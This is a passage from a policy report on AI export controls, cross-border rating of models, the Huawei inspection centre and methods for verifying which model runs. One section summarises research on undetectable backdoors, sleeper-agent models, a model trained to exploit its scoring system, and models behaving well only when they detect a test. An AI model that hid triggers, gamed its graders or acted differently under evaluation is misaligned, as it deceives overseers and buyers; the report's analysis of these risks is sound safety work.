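| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None; the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ |
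| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, described the rule as if a model needed a licence only when it met both the parameter threshold and the condition on important data. Akin reads the rule considerably more broadly, as does ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. On their reading, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence even if its developer had used no important data.

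The number of parameters is the most important threshold for now, because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Many of them build models that use only a small part of the network for any given text. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them at a time on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token). That is less than a tenth of the first threshold, but the model still meets the second. A developer could avoid the second threshold by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, already falls below it, but *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) counts it among the world's top ten.

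The ranking threshold is vague. ChinaTalk explains that the draft refers to public evaluations by leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations without naming any, and that a high rank on a single measure, such as overall performance, worldwide use or safety, could be enough to meet the threshold. If a rating body published a list of the ten safest models, a Chinese developer might, perversely, need an export licence because its model was on the list.

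The effect on foreign users depends on how they get the model:

| Way of supplying a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's device | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| A new release of open weights | Automatic licence, with approval almost immediately after filing |
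| Installation on the provider's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installation on another company's servers abroad | Licence |

The American letter stopped hosted access, which the Chinese draft does not restrict. The Chinese draft instead controls transfers of weights, which Anthropic did not offer its customers. China's approach fits an industry that publishes many of its weights. The published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are already outside the controls under the exception for public technology, but Baidu could not use that exception for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

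If the draft becomes law, every large open release will need a licence from the commerce ministry. Approval would be automatic, but the ministry could later make it slower or conditional. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. Announcement No. 48 applies this duty to sales of technology, licences for use abroad and transfers of control to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what, but it is not the same as permission. On 22 October an account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax,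 had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and, in December 2025, agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026. Under the new list's rule on foreign owners, they could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, without using their powers over foreign investment.

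The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to keep terrorists, criminals and other hostile groups from using AI against critical systems. That explains the entry on malicious code, but it fits the entry on leading models less well, since two of that entry's thresholds measure size, the third measures rank, and none measures how much harm a model could do. ChinaTalk's explanation, that this entry mainly protects intellectual property, seems more likely.

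The comment period ended on 15 November. Shortly afterwards, in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences defended the controls as a routine exercise of sovereignty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the list as a proposal, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version. Until they do, exporters must register but do not need the proposed licences.

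### Why governments still want exports

Most of the cost of a model comes from training it, before the first sale. Foreign customers help pay for that training and for the next model. Exports also make buyers dependent on the exporting country. A hospital that builds its software around one country's models, chips and cloud services will find it expensive to change supplier, and technical standards tend to follow the products that people already use.

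The American AI Exports Program aims at all of these benefits. President Trump created it on 23 July 2025 with the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications in fields such as health care and farming, designed for particular countries or regions. The Commerce Department works with other agencies to choose among the proposals, and the government can support the selected ones with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims include spreading American standards and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

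This offer became harder to sell after the June suspension. The think tank CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the United States would find it hard to convince them again that it is reliable. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicted that some countries would turn to Chinese models. These are commentators' judgments, not sales figures, but they are plausible because the suspension made no exception for allies.

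China has gained much of its influence by publishing model weights. ChinaTalk describes this as a close follower's strategy of giving up revenue in exchange for trust, worldwide use and a recognised brand. Developers can still charge for hosted access. Foreign programmers adapt the free models and write tools for them, which makes the next Chinese model easier to adopt. China also uses its export rules to reward its partners. Its commerce ministry promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China initiated, for joint work on training, technology and rules.

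### Distillation as a reason to withhold

Selling access to a model can also help a competitor copy it through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so a competitor can use it even when the seller offers the model only as a hosted service.

Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in its accusation against Alibaba. If each produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba would have collected about 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace a model's basic training, but it could still be valuable later in training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach skills such as programming.

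In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. "Open source is not open season on American IP," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security called it technically weak, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable had any influence. Fable was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July.

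Three American security agencies widened the accusation on 8 September with an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is indeed common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

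If the American official is right, every sale of access abroad slightly reduces the developer's lead. The developer can check its customers' identities, limit how much each account may use, or release its best models abroad later than at home. A ban on users from one country is less effective, because people get around it through resellers and false accounts, as they did with Claude in China. A foreign rating adds little to this risk, because a tester may need thousands of answers, while Anthropic's accusation concerned tens of millions.

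### When a rating is worth accepting

Suppose a developer could earn $5 billion in a foreign market. Without a rating, it has a 20% chance of admission, so the market's expected value is 0.2 × 5 = $1 billion. If submitting to a rating raises the chance to 70%, the expected value rises to $3.5 billion, so the rating is worth $2.5 billion before costs. These figures, and the ones that follow, are invented.

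The 70% chance of admission already accounts for the possibility that the model fails the test. For example, if the model has an 80% chance of passing, and the importing state admits 85% of models that pass and 10% of those that fail, its chance of admission is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7.

But a published failure can also drive away customers in other countries. If that would cost the developer $2 billion, a 20% risk of failing costs it $0.4 billion on average. The test may also expose trade secrets. If they are worth $10 billion and the chance of a leak is 10%, the average cost is $1 billion. The developer still gains $1.1 billion by submitting to the test, but other assumptions reverse the result:

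| Situation (amounts in billions of dollars) | Extra sales | Cost of failing | Cost of disclosure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Chance of a leak is 30% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Chance of passing is 40% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Importer ignores the result | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| Open weights, with a tenth of the income | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

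In the starting example, the developer should refuse if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 21%. A developer that sees the tester as part of a rival government could easily think the chance is that high. Better protection of secrets can therefore persuade more developers to take part than a more accurate test would.

The American order against DeepSeek resembles the case in which the importer ignores the test result, because the order would have stood whatever DeepSeek scored. An importing state that wants foreign developers to submit to tests has to commit in advance to admitting at least some of the developers that pass.

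If the only reason to refuse a test were the risk of failing, buyers could learn something from a refusal. Good developers would volunteer, buyers would become more suspicious of the rest, and the remaining developers would face more pressure to take the test. In the starting example, a rating would be worth $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion if the chance of admission without one fell from 20% to 10%. This pressure is weaker between rivals because a developer with an excellent model may refuse to protect its secrets. The importer cannot tell that developer from one that expects to fail.

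The exporting government has its own interests and can overrule the developer. Under the Chinese draft, a company would probably need a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to a foreign laboratory, even if the laboratory only wanted to test them. A government that values influence abroad may also want a rating more than the developer does, and could pay for the tests or make them a condition of export support.

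Open weights weaken the developer's incentive in several ways. The developer earns little from most users, so wider admission brings in little money, as the last row of the table shows. (That row assumes the remaining secrets are worth half as much because the weights are already public.) Many people will also use the model whether or not their government admits it. The rater can test the weights without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so the developer benefits from a good result without disclosing anything more.

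A rating body is most useful to developers that sell to cautious foreign customers, such as banks that want hosted access with a contract. Some Chinese developers are moving toward this kind of business. Z.ai, for instance, now offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

### Why importers also want assured supply

Before June, an importing state could treat a cut-off as a theoretical risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to the strongest models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. It adds that ordinary plans for supplier failure do not cover this risk, because the provider cannot restore a service that its own government has ordered it to stop.

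In another invented example, a foreign hosted model is worth 10 a year to a country's hospitals, and a weaker model that they can download and run themselves is worth 7. If the hosted model is cut off without warning, the interruption and switching to another model cost 30. The hosted model is the better choice only while the chance of a cut-off is below 10% a year, because at 10% the expected loss of 3 cancels its advantage.

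A better safety score would not change that comparison, but a notice period could. If 90 days' notice halved the cost of a cut-off from 30 to 15, the hospitals could accept a cut-off risk of up to 20% a year. A rating body could help by publishing the terms of supply alongside its test results, including who can switch the model off, under which law, and how much notice they must give. It could not guarantee those terms, since a government order can override a contract.

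If an exporter can withhold a technology, importers may build their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo even though most of its members were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as evidence that friendly states will duplicate a vital service if one country controls it. But few countries could do the same with AI, because the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for leading models.

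An importer could instead ask for a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre. The developer of a closed model is likely to resist, because the weights are its most valuable secret. The developer could also need a licence under the Chinese draft. An importer can get open weights without negotiating and keep them, which is part of their appeal to governments that worry about Washington.

They are only partial insurance, though. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later models, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. The importer would keep its old copy, but that copy would fall further behind with each new generation, including in cyber defence, where attackers may already be using a newer model.

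## Inspecting a rival's product without taking its secrets

A developer will submit its model to a rival's inspectors only if it expects them to protect its secrets. Britain worked on this problem with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, British staff with security clearance examined Huawei's products in a building that Huawei owned. They found hundreds of flaws, but for years they could not show that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. In 2020 American chip sanctions made Huawei's future equipment too hard to check, and the British government ordered the company's removal from 5G networks. With an AI model, inspectors can more easily show that the copy they tested matches the one in use, but it is much harder for them to work out what the model will do.

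### A British centre inside a Chinese company

BT, Britain's largest telecoms operator, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. As Huawei won more British customers, the government persuaded it to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

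Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2019. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The director in 2013 had been a deputy director at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The centre started slowly because Huawei did not begin to release all the code the centre needed until March 2012, 16 months after the opening.

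The Intelligence and Security Committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review that the criticism prompted, came to the opposite conclusion. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose code was in its products, so outsiders would have had trouble getting access to everything. As employees, the staff could see the code, talk to the engineers and look up known defects in Huawei's internal database. The government kept them on Huawei's payroll but took more control over the centre:

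| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Paying for the centre and employing its staff | Huawei |
| Vetting the staff and leading the choice of senior managers | GCHQ |
| Approving the list of products to examine | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ |
| Auditing the centre's independence every year | Ernst & Young, at the government's expense |
| Supervising the centre and reporting on it every year | An oversight board, with the head of the NCSC in the chair and a Huawei executive as deputy |

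The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. Huawei's secrets also had some protection. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams approved the new building, and Huawei's headquarters separately accredited it to hold all the company's source code.

Huawei funded the centre, but the auditors found no major concerns about the centre's independence, and the oversight board, which included a Huawei executive, unanimously approved some very harsh judgments of Huawei's products.

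### Matching the code to the network

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads only the source code has to trust that the company built the binary from that code and nothing else. The centre therefore tried to build each product itself and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped, a check it called binary equivalence.

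The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* described two obstacles to inspecting Huawei's products. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. It sent everything again in 2017, and all the new packages contained more code. Huawei also could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same source. After a great deal of work on four products, the engineers succeeded with one. The board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

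A year later, no British operator had been able to install that one product, because it depended on versions of other software that the networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools were out of date or produced different results from the same input. These faults seem more like disorder than a plan to deceive inspectors, but they made deception possible.

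Progress came late, and the table shows how little of the range it covered. Each report describes the previous calendar year.

| Report | Product evaluations | Progress on matching source to binary |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product could be built repeatably |
| 2019 | 39 | Tests of four products exposed wider flaws in the build process |
| 2020 | 42 | The centre verified eight product builds |
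| 2021 | 24, during the pandemic | Progress in line with expectations |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains why eight verified builds were only a partial success. Huawei had treated each match as a special project instead of changing its normal process, so the NCSC doubted that the results would last. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the centre had to analyse each one. The centre could not use inspections from other countries, because Huawei offered no evidence that those countries had the same versions.

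The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that matching a binary to its source code gives no assurance about the quality or security of that code. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and considerably more in 2019. Some were basic, such as default passwords. When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, the repair introduced another major fault.

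The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. But it could hardly rule out that a few were deliberate, since a careful saboteur would make a planted flaw look like an ordinary mistake. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody could check more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. Britain therefore never relied on the centre alone, and also had operators design their networks so that a flaw in one part would be hard to reach and easy to notice.

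### How American sanctions ended the arrangement

In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) still thought Britain could manage the risk by limiting where operators used Huawei's equipment. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced many American components with its own designs.

On 15 May 2020 Washington closed that route. Under the new rule, any chip factory in the world that used controlled American technology needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had helped to design. The NCSC considered two options for Huawei. Huawei could rebuild its products around standard chips from other companies, which would be risky given its record in engineering. Or it could develop chips and the tools to make them without American technology, which would normally take decades. In the second case, the inspectors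 would also have to examine many new and unknown tools, and the NCSC warned that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the resulting equipment.

The sanctions also affected the inspectors. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the Entity List, which had already delayed its purchases of testing tools. The new rule could have stopped Huawei from sending it designs and binaries. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that the centre was able to continue its work after it was transferred to a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei.

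On 14 July 2020 the government announced its decision in DCMS's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). As Baker McKenzie summarised it, Huawei could supply no new 5G equipment from 31 December 2020, and operators had to remove their existing Huawei equipment by the end of 2027. The NCSC's stated reason was that it could not count on being able to check future equipment. It had not found a Chinese backdoor in the existing equipment. The argument is sound but incomplete. The American government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and the sanctions gave Britain a technical reason to do so.

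A third country can therefore undermine an inspection that two others have agreed on. This matters for AI because the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips. If an Indian or Brazilian laboratory tested Chinese models on American hardware, a change in American export rules could interrupt its work.

### What a tester can see

For an AI model, the weights correspond to Huawei's binary. The nearest thing to source code is the training data and the training program, and training is the build. An inspector cannot realistically repeat it. The cost would be enormous for a leading model, and the result would probably not match exactly, because thousands of chips add numbers in a varying order and the rounding errors differ. The weights are also not readable in the way that source code is. Inspectors therefore learn about a model mainly by using it, and what they learn depends on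 their access:

| Access | What the tester can learn | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosted service | How the current version answers with all filters on | Little more than any customer can obtain |
| Hosted service with filters off | The full ability of the model | Dangerous answers, and how much the filters hold back |
| Weights | Internal activity, and behaviour after someone has removed the safeguards | The whole product if the model is closed, almost nothing new if it is open |
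| Training records | Where the data came from, what the developer tested, and who could have tampered with the model | Training methods, business secrets and perhaps personal data |

Hosted access carries some risk for the developer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that the last layer of two small OpenAI models could be recovered through the public service for less than $20. That layer is a tiny part of a model, and companies can block this method. In the joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had more access to the closed American models than the public does.

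The tester has secrets to protect too. When it tests a hosted model, the provider can read every question and could train the next version on them. Some questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks may also be sensitive. If the model's weights are open, the tester can run it on its own computers and keep the questions private, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Better access can make a large difference to what an audit finds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to discover it. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send the model questions failed. Four teams and one purpose-built model are a small sample, but the result is what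 one would expect, and it suggests that a rating body should claim less when it has only hosted access than when it has the weights.

A developer of a closed model could follow Huawei's example and let inspectors use the weights only in a guarded building. The developer would own the building and the computers, which would stay offline, and the importing state would vet the inspectors. Security would have to be tight because a model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief would need only computers to run the stolen model, whereas someone who stole Huawei's source code would still have needed factories to make the equipment.

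Training records are harder to inspect than weights, because the tester also has to know that they are complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power used in training and had no independent way to check them. If a developer left out a training run, the tester might never know. The British inspectors faced a similar problem when they found that Huawei had sent them incomplete source code.

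### Showing which model is running

Once a tester has examined one copy of a model, buyers need to know that they have the same one. They can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the files of weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code unpredictably. Constructing two different files with the same code would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

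A rating body could print the hash of the tested weights on its certificate. A hospital that downloaded the model would calculate the hash of its own copy, and a match would mean its weights are identical to the tested ones. This check takes minutes, whereas Huawei's inspectors had to rebuild complex software to make a comparable one.

The match shows that the files are the same, but not how the model behaves. If the hospital's supplier later retrains the model, its hash will change, but someone has to recalculate it to detect the change. The new hash will not show whether the change was serious, because compressing the weights to save memory alters the hash as completely as removing every safeguard does. A rating body would have to decide which changes require a new test.

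For a hosted model there is a further gap, since the provider could publish the hash of the rated weights and run a different model. Secure hardware can narrow this gap through remote attestation, which works in four steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the service starts, the chip calculates hashes of the software and the weights as they enter a protected area of memory.
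3. A customer or inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with the hashes.
4. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the rated model.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old answer. The protected memory keeps the machine's operator from reading its contents, so a tester could in principle run secret questions on secret weights without either side seeing the other's. Apple already uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service, where an iPhone sends data to a server only after verifying that the server runs software Apple has published for inspection.

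Zhu and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) that Nvidia's version slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%, and hardly at all for large models. Security is a bigger problem than speed, because the owner of a machine can tamper with it physically. In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost under $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations. A provider that wanted to deceive a foreign inspector would have the physical access this attack needs.

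The buyer also has to trust the chip maker, and the leading makers of such chips are American. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied existed. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American model is, and Washington would probably not accept a Chinese chip's signature either. The two could instead require hardware that both had examined, or attestations from two chips of different origin. Ansari suggests aiming for a chip that shows when somebody has broken into it, which is a more modest goal than a chip that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals on the same principle, but someone has to return to check them.

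Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip. Such a proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a sealed envelope, hides the contents and keeps the developer from changing them. When the tester sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The tester can check the proof without receiving the weights.

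Proving that an answer came from the declared model takes a lot of computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the answers to a test of 1,000 questions would take one machine about ten days, and leading models are many times larger. The tester could reduce the time by waiting until it had received all the answers, then demanding proofs for a random sample. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of its answers, a sample of 60 would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one substitution. Those 60 proofs would take about 15 hours.

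Proofs about training are much further from practical use. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took many thousands of steps. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty would most need, including proofs of training and meters built into chips, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

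### What testing can miss

All three techniques identify a model or show that it produced an answer, but none can establish that the model is safe. That judgement depends on the test, and a tester can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir analysed this problem theoretically in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a dishonest company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The company can build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by slightly changing an application. Without the key, someone who can only send inputs has no practical way to find even one that triggers the backdoor, unless they can break a standard form of cryptography.

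For certain simple kinds of model, the paper also proves that even an inspector with the weights and all the training data could not tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one. This does not show that every large language model could hide a backdoor so well. But *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) extends the idea to the type of network that language models use. It presents backdoors that an inspector with the weights could not trigger by searching for the right input.

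Experiments with ordinary training methods have produced more mixed results. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. A few months later, other researchers at the company found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when the models were about to misbehave, though the artificial way they had learned the behaviour may have made it easier to detect. The measurement also requires access to the weights or the developer's help, which is another reason to prefer a rating based on more than a model's answers to questions.

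Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

A dishonest developer could also exploit this ability. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Investigators exposed the fraud in 2015 after measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to test models on tasks that look exactly like real work, and to keep monitoring them after approval. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews, likewise treats audits before release as only one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigating incidents. Monitoring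 in use creates a privacy problem, because the most realistic material is what customers type.

A certificate can therefore state that a competent tester with a certain level of access and effort looked for hidden behaviour and found none, but not that none exists. That may be good enough for a recruitment tool, but the buyer of a model that runs a power grid should also limit what the model can reach, as the British operators did with Huawei's equipment.

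### When inspection reveals too much

More access would improve most of these tests, but rivals have reasons to refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this dilemma explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement must let inspectors see enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that their government gains a military advantage (the security requirement). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there is no agreement, even when both sides would be better off with one.

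Their model makes the first requirement precise. In each period, a state can pay a cost *k* for a secret weapons programme, which succeeds with probability *λ* and then brings a gain *G*. Success reveals itself. If the programme has not yet succeeded, inspectors detect it with probability *τ*. The chance that the cheating comes to light is therefore *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*), and the state then loses *S*, the most that the other side could offer it for complying. Ignoring the difference between present and future gains, the agreement deters cheating if

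[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 60 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10 for *S*, the right side is 5, so *τ* has to be at least 0.44. If inspection stays safe for the inspected state up to a *τ* of 0.6, an agreement is possible anywhere between 0.44 and 0.6. But if inspectors already learn too much at 0.3, no agreement can work.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which their spies could count without inspectors. The theory can be useful here without explaining every failure. Other scholars put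 more weight on domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are hard to satisfy because safe inspections reveal too little.

Rating a civilian AI model is usually less dangerous than inspecting a weapons site. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be mild where private firms own the sites, a free press already reports on them, and few other secrets are kept there. A company that sells a model for writing emails nearly fits this description. Failure also does less harm, because the importing state can refuse the model, whereas a failed arms agreement may lead to an arms race or war.

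The conflict becomes severe when the exporting state's army or intelligence services use the same model, because an inspector who finds a way to hijack the civilian version may also be able to hijack the military one. The Huawei centre shows how inspection can give a foreign intelligence agency this kind of knowledge. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But in 2019 it found one so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until Britain had protected its own networks, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. The delay was reasonable for Britain, but Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries, and for a time the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, knew more about the flaw than Huawei did. There is no sign that GCHQ exploited it, but a Chinese official deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors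 would notice that it could have.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They expect agreements to be hardest when the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Leading AI models increasingly meet both conditions. The same skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and a bank and an air force can use the same set of weights.

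A rating body could make inspection less risky by separating the people who find flaws from the governments that might exploit them. It could report each flaw to the developer first, allow a fixed period for repairs, and give the importing state only a grade until then. This protects the exporting state but leaves the importer exposed until the flaw is fixed, and British officials chose the opposite order when the danger was great enough. Rivals would have to agree on who learns of a flaw first before any inspection begins.

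Open weights remove much of the dilemma. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the importing state can monitor the model without the exporter's cooperation, as the naval powers did with warships.

Inspecting an open-weight model shifts some of the danger to its users. The provider of a hosted model can fix a published flaw for everyone, but Z.ai cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded. A tester may therefore have to warn users quietly, or describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Most developers of open models also keep their training records secret, so an importer worried about planted backdoors faces the original dilemma again. It can examine the weights freely, but it needs the developer's cooperation to learn how they were produced.

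## Aircraft certificates between rival countries

The country that designs an aircraft certifies the design, and importing countries usually check only part of that work before they accept it. Rivals do this too, and Chinese airlines fly many American Boeings. But trust between regulators takes years to build, and one bad certificate can damage it. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but the aircraft still had no European certificate in November 2026. In 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American regulator did, and Chinese airlines did not fly it again until more than two years after the American regulator had cleared it.

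### Type certificates and validation

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. The regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed issues a type certificate for the design. The country where the owner registers the aircraft issues a certificate of airworthiness for that individual aircraft.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for airworthiness. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, obliges member states to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if these meet the minimum standards. ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022) explains that this duty does not extend to type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design. When Air China began flying the C919 from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar on 12 August 2026, the aircraft's first international route, Mongolia could in principle admit it on the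 basis of its Chinese certificate of airworthiness. A Mongolian airline that wanted to register a C919 would need Mongolia's regulator to accept the design.

Regulators call this second step validation. The importing authority studies the home authority's evidence, adds tests where it has doubts, and issues its own certificate. How much it repeats usually depends on a bilateral agreement. FAA's *Bilateral Airworthiness Agreements* (1982), a guide by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, sets out the usual terms:

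- The exporting authority certifies that the product meets the importing state's requirements, and the importing state treats this as its own finding.
- The importing state may add requirements to reach the level of safety it demands of similar domestic products.
- If the two disagree about what a rule means, the state that wrote the rule decides.
- Either side can leave on 60 days' notice, for any reason.

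The importing state therefore keeps its own standards and relies on the exporting state only to check that the product meets them. Before the United States signed such an agreement, the FAA assessed the other regulator's competence, the country's laws and the state of its industry. By 1982 the United States had 24 agreements, including ones with Poland, Romania and Czechoslovakia. American officials were thus willing to rely on inspectors from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact during the Cold War where they considered the trade worthwhile. Some agreements covered only certain products, and the Soviet Union itself had no agreement.

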